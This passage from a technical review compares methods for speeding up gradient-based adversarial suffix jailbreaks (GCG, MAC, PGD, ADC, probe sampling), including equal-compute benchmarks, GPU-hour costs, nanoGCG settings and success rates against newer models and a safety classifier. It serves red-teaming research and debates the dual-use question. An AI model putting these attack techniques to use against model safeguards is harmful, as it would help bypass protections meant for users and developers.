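Here g_t is the new gradient, m_t is the average used to rank the replacements, and μ sets the weight of past gradients. If μ is 0.5, the newest gradient gets 50% of the weight, the one before it 25%, and so on. A token that looks good for several suffixes in a row then ranks above one that looks good only once. The average takes almost no computation, but it can be out of date, since a replacement at one position changes which tokens would help at the others.

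In a test on Vicuna-7B that optimized one suffix for several requests, MAC had a 48.6% success rate after 20 steps, compared with 38.1% for GCG. The two methods do nearly the same work per step, so the comparison is fair in terms of compute. But 20 steps is a small fraction of the standard 500, so the result shows a faster start and not necessarily a higher final success rate. One of the two best attacks that *Claudini*'s agents developed against a safety classifier also used momentum, combined with another method's way of choosing candidates.

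A step that takes more computation can also save time overall. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the fixed target opening with a score for the harmfulness of the model's replies. This avoids optimizing for an opening that isn't followed by a harmful reply, but the search has to generate replies and evaluate each candidate against several of them. A step takes up to 9.4 times as much computation as in GCG, or two to three times as much while the replies are still harmless. The method still had a higher success rate than GCG for the same running time.

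### Continuous searches

Like GBDA, PGD and ADC optimize a continuous relaxation, in which each position in the suffix holds a weighted mixture of tokens, instead of testing separate candidates. PGD (projected gradient descent) adjusts the weights, then projects them back to a valid mixture. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, so about 170 steps take as much computation as one GCG step with 512 candidates. However, a mixture may have a low loss while the actual tokens nearest to it do not. Earlier attacks of this kind had mostly failed, and Geisler and colleagues attribute PGD's success to careful control of this error. They report that PGD is up to ten times as fast as the best discrete searches for the same attack results. Part of the difference is that PGD processes many requests on the GPU at once, while GCG processes many candidates for one request. PGD therefore suits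 large test sets better than a single urgent request. ADC (adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimization) starts with broad mixtures and gradually narrows them until each position holds one token. *Claudini*'s agents built their best general-purpose attack by merging two variants of ADC.

### Removing the backward pass

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, from May 2026, replaces only the backward pass, so the possible saving depends on the number of candidates, B. A GCG step takes as much compute as B + 3 forward passes, and the backward pass accounts for two of them. Even if predicting the gradient took no compute, the method would save only 2/(B + 3) of the compute per step.

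| Candidates per step | FLOPs saved | Largest possible speedup in FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.4% | 1.004-fold |
| 64 | 3.0% | 1.03-fold |
| 16 | 10.5% | 1.12-fold |
| 1 | 50% | 2-fold |

Gradient prediction therefore becomes more useful as other methods reduce the computation spent on scoring, but the gain is still small for most versions of GCG. With probe sampling, which does the equivalent of about 79 forward passes per step, it could save 2.5% of the computation per step. It could save more in continuous attacks such as PGD, which don't score a batch of candidates. The backward pass takes two-thirds of their computation, so removing it could cut FLOPs per step by up to a factor of three if the predictions are accurate enough to guide the search.

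Any error in the prediction also makes the shortlists worse, so the search may need more steps. With 512 candidates per step, two extra steps in a run of 500 would cancel the saving.

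## Equal-compute comparisons and the cost of red-teaming

Published speedups over GCG range from 1.5-fold for MAGIC to 38-fold for ACG, but they can't be ranked because they measure different things. Probe sampling's 5.6-fold figure refers to time per step, *Faster-GCG*'s sevenfold figure to running time per request, and PGD's tenfold figure to the time needed to reach the same attack results. The studies also use different target models, judges and stopping rules. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) applies common rules to all its attacks and defenses because differing query budgets and selection criteria make separate studies hard to compare.

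Even plain GCG's performance depends on the implementation. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing models against attacks, reports up to 28% higher success on some models after correcting how text is converted to tokens. GCG edits tokens, but users of a hosted model can only send text. If a request ends in "foot" and the suffix begins with "ball", the two may merge into the single token "football", and the model then receives a different sequence from the one the search scored. Older implementations miss such merges because they check the suffix on its own. In 3,000 GCG runs, checking the whole conversation caught 2% more token sequences that text can't produce, and 94% of the runs contained some. A new method with this correction could beat an older implementation of GCG without searching any better.

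Giving every method the same number of steps doesn't make a comparison fair either, because steps can take very different amounts of computation, depending mostly on how many candidates they score. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), for example, allows each method 300 steps and uses *nanoGCG* as its GCG baseline.

### Thirty-three methods at equal compute

*Claudini* gave 33 published methods the same budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs per run, about what 500 steps of GCG took on Llama-2-7B-Chat in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Each method had to find a 15-token suffix that would make the model output ten random tokens, with no request in the input. Because the targets were random, a method couldn't do well just by exploiting phrases the model already tends to produce. *Claudini* also removed most components specific to jailbreaking, such as extra weight on the word "Sure" and judges that score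 replies for harmfulness.

The table shows the average final loss on five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, the loss on Llama-2-7B alone, and the five-model average after tuning the method's settings. A dash marks methods with no reported tuned average.

| Method | Average loss | Llama-2-7B | Average after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 3.43 | 3.69 | 2.51 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 3.42 | 2.74 |
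| MC-GCG | 3.88 | 3.56 | 3.20 |
| Probe sampling | 4.10 | 4.12 | – |
| GCG | 4.43 | 4.15 | 3.26 |
| PGD | 4.44 | 3.54 | – |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.63 | 6.03 |
| MAGIC | 5.18 | 5.39 | 4.56 |
| ACG | 6.43 | 6.30 | – |
| *Faster-GCG* | 10.83 | 12.38 | – |

Here, I-GCG refers to a 2024 method by Li, Guo and colleagues that changes how gradients pass through the model. Many papers use that name for Jia and colleagues' method, whose multi-token search appears here as MC-GCG.

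The losses are probably averages per token, although the paper's formula adds them up. Guessing uniformly among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.4 per token, or 104 for the whole target, and the weakest methods ended at about 14, much closer to the per-token figure. If the losses are averages, GCG's average of 4.43 means the models gave a typical target token a probability of about 1%. Most methods were therefore still far from forcing the models to produce the target when the compute ran out.

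Probe sampling's final loss was 0.33 lower than GCG's, a small difference compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.8 for probe sampling, depending on the model). Those standard deviations describe single runs, so they don't rule out a real difference in the averages. But more than 90% of the gain came from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. On Llama-2-7B, the two methods' losses were nearly equal, at 4.12 and 4.15, whereas Zhao and colleagues had reported that probe sampling raised attack success by 12 points on the chat version of that model.

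A small difference in final loss can mean a large speedup, depending on how much extra compute lowers the loss. If doubling the compute late in a run lowered the loss by only 0.2, a method that ended 0.33 lower would be about three times as efficient. If doubling the compute lowered the loss by 1, the same gap would mean a speedup of only 1.26 times. The task may also put probe sampling at a disadvantage, since a small draft model might be worse at ranking candidates when the target is ten random tokens instead of an ordinary sentence.

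ACG did worse than GCG on all five models, by between 1.7 and 2.2. Such a consistent gap is unlikely to be chance. The result does not refute the 38-fold claim, however, because every method had the same amount of compute and gained nothing from stopping early. The comparison also did not measure running time or memory use, where ACG's smaller batches might help. ACG's schedules may also suit a different run length.

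*Faster-GCG* seems to have failed on this task rather than just searched slightly less well. Its loss on Llama-2-7B was higher than uniform guessing would give, yet on Gemma-2-2B it reached 3.93, close to ACG's 3.84. ADC's results also varied widely across models. It had the lowest loss of any published method on Gemma-2-2B, at 0.27, but did worse than GCG on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. A different choice of models could easily change the order in the middle of the table.

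A lower loss does not always mean a more successful attack. In a separate test, *Claudini* used each method to optimize a suffix on one harmful request, then tried that suffix on 40 others. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. TAO reached the lowest loss on the original request, 0.01, but its suffix succeeded on only 30% of the others. I-GCG had a loss of 0.02 and succeeded on 47.5%, the best result for a published method.

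### How much tuning matters

*Claudini* also ran an automated search for better settings for 25 of the methods, with 100 trials each on Qwen-2.5-7B, then tested the 12 best configurations on new targets and all five models. Tuning lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, more than three times the gap between GCG and probe sampling. Tuned GCG nearly matched the best average for any published method with standard settings, which was 3.23.

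MAC's advantage over GCG was 0.58 before tuning and 0.52 after, which suggests that momentum provides a benefit that better settings can't. MC-GCG's advantage shrank from 0.55 to 0.06, so changing several tokens at once may mostly make up for poor settings elsewhere in the search.

Settings that work on one model can make an attack less effective on another. With tuned settings, ADC's loss fell from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen-2.5-7B but rose from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama-2-7B. Tuning also takes a lot of compute, since 100 trials require at least 100 runs. It makes sense for a tester who will run the attack on thousands of requests, but not for someone who wants to test a few.

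Many papers compare a tuned new method with GCG at its original settings. Zhao and colleagues, for example, chose the probe set size and the filter constant R on a validation set but kept the original GCG settings for the baseline. Because *Claudini* did not tune probe sampling, it is unclear how much a draft model would add to a well-tuned GCG. *Claudini*'s AI agents then wrote attacks with lower average losses than any of the published methods, tuned or untuned.

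### GPU-hours for a safety test

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. We can estimate GCG's compute time from Zhao and colleagues' step times on Llama-2-7B-Chat. At 9.2 seconds per step, running 500 steps for each of 100 requests takes 460,000 seconds on one A100, or about 128 hours. The table applies the same calculation to their faster versions of GCG and to larger tests.

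| Method | 100 requests | 500 requests | 100 requests, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 128 h | 639 h | 1,278 h |
| GCG with annealing | 38 h | 188 h | 375 h |
| Probe sampling | 36 h | 181 h | 361 h |
| Probe sampling with annealing | 22 h | 111 h | 222 h |

At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the 100-request test would cost $256 with GCG and $44 with probe sampling and annealing. Neither is much for a company, but the difference grows when a team tests many models, or tests the same model after every round of training. The estimates exclude the cost of judging the replies and choosing a draft model. They also assume every search runs to the end, so early stopping could reduce them.

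The time saved by a faster search can be used to test more requests. In the time GCG takes to attack 100 requests, probe sampling could attack about 350. For a success rate near 70%, the larger sample would narrow the 95% margin of error from about 9 percentage points to 5. Many differences between GCG variants are smaller than 9 points.

Testers could also repeat each search from different random seeds. This shows how much the success rate varies by chance and can find weaknesses that one run would miss. If a search has a 30% chance of jailbreaking the model on a particular request, a single run will usually fail and make the model look safe on that request, but three independent runs have a 66% chance of succeeding at least once.

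Adversarial training needs far more attacks. At the same rate, generating 10,000 suffixes would take about 12,800 GPU-hours with full GCG runs, compared with 2,200 with probe sampling and annealing. Even with the faster method, developers would probably have to shorten the searches or reuse suffixes.

Training against GCG doesn't necessarily protect a model from other attacks. Developers trained a model called R2D2 specifically to resist GCG, but Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) jailbroke it on every request they tested. They used a handwritten prompt template and a random search for a suffix that made a word such as "Sure" more likely. Their search needed the model's output probabilities but no gradients.

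### nanoGCG and current practice

Several of the speedups are available in *nanoGCG*, a package that Gray Swan AI released so that people could test their own models with little setup. Members of the company's founding team had helped develop GCG.

By default, *nanoGCG* runs the original search, with one token change per candidate, no buffer and no draft model. Users can turn on probe sampling, multi-token changes, a buffer and early stopping.

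Another option replaces the usual loss with mellowmax, a soft version of the maximum. For n values ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, it is:

M = (1/a) log[(1/n) Σ exp(aℓᵢ)]

The constant a sets how strongly the largest values dominate. Suppose nine target tokens have a loss of 0.1 and the tenth has a loss of 3. Their average is 0.39, but with a set to 1, mellowmax gives 1.10. The search therefore puts more weight on the one token that could keep the model from producing the opening.

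A "*nanoGCG* baseline" can mean very different amounts of search. The default settings are 250 steps and 512 candidates, or 128,000 evaluations per request, which is half as many as in the original experiments. The basic example in the documentation uses 500 steps but only 64 candidates, or 32,000 evaluations. The probe sampling example sets R to 64, the value with the lowest success rate in Zhao and colleagues' tests, although the default is 8. Someone who copies that example may therefore get a fast but weak attack.

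Researchers still use and improve GCG in 2026. In September, *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a framework that runs many short searches and continues only the promising ones. The paper reports that adding the framework to several GCG-based attacks increases success and reduces optimization time.

Routine testing often skips the search. The open-source vulnerability scanner garak includes GCG, but the live search is off by default, and a default test combines 13 stored suffixes with two requests instead. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* also uses stored suffixes for GCG. Two of its five come from the original GCG repository, and three were generated on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. However, it generates new suffixes for each request when it tests Jia and colleagues' method.

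Stored suffixes can be tried on closed models and take almost no compute, but they test only whether old attacks transfer. A model can resist all of them and still be vulnerable to a suffix optimized against it. Searching for such a suffix is a stronger test, and faster search methods reduce the compute it requires, at least for developers who have the weights.

### Larger and newer models

Success rates on Llama-2 and Vicuna are a poor guide to current models. Tan and colleagues ran GCG against three newer models and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. GCG succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% with Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% with GPT-OSS-20B. It succeeded more often on requests for harmful code, at 66.1%, 63.4% and 12.3%.

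Tan and colleagues conclude that GCG becomes less effective as models grow, but their three models also differ in developer and training. To limit compute, they used 100 candidates and 200 steps, only 8% of the standard number of evaluations. GCG may need a longer search on larger models, so the 4% result doesn't show that GPT-OSS-20B would resist a full search.

*Risk Under Pressure* provides a better test of the effect of model size because it compares models from one family. After ten steps, GCG had succeeded on 99% of requests with the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 81% with the 3-billion version and 73% with the 7-billion version. Reaching 50% success took 20 trillion FLOPs on the smallest model and 400 trillion on the largest. Much of that 20-fold increase is due to the extra compute needed to run a model with about 14 times as many parameters.

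Other results suggest that this kind of search still works on recent models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report 88.7% success on Qwen3.5-4B with the revised version of *Faster-GCG*. *Claudini*'s best tuned version of a published attack made Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, output a chosen word in 82% of cases. Forcing one word is easier than getting a detailed harmful answer, but the result shows that the search can work on a 70-billion-parameter model.

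### Who benefits from faster attacks

Anyone with a model's weights can use a faster search to attack the model as well as test it. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) acknowledges that its own automated attack could reveal failures that weaker tests miss but could also help people bypass safeguards at scale.

Zhao and colleagues argue that faster search helps researchers make models safer, and say they know of no model with which their algorithm would enable real-world harm that was otherwise impossible. *Claudini* adds that the vulnerabilities exist whether or not anyone publishes the attacks, and that secrecy mainly helps attackers who find them independently. Zhao and colleagues also note that fine-tuning on a few examples can remove a model's safety training, which is another option for people who have its weights.

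The case for caution is that the compute an attack needs helps protect the model. *Risk Under Pressure* argues that increasing the compute needed could protect a model as effectively as lowering the attack's success rate. By that reasoning, a published speedup weakens every open model people have already downloaded, because its developer can't recall or update those copies.

For a single request, though, the time GCG takes was never likely to stop an attacker. Probe sampling with annealing saves about an hour on a full search, which is unlikely to decide whether the attack happens. A tester who needs hundreds of searches for a reliable estimate gains more. Attackers gain most when they also need many searches, for example to find a suffix that works on several models.

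Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how well suffixes transfer to closed models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that some do, but newer evidence is less clear. In *Risk Under Pressure*, suffixes optimized on another open model succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. That rate is low, but an attacker can try many suffixes, and a faster search produces more of them.

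Attackers without the weights also have methods that take less compute than GCG. On Qwen2.5-7B, *Risk Under Pressure* found that GCG took about 400 trillion FLOPs to reach 50% success. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request after each failure, took 39 trillion, and a set of fixed prompt templates took 23 trillion. A version of GCG that needed a fifth of the compute would still take about twice as much as PAIR.
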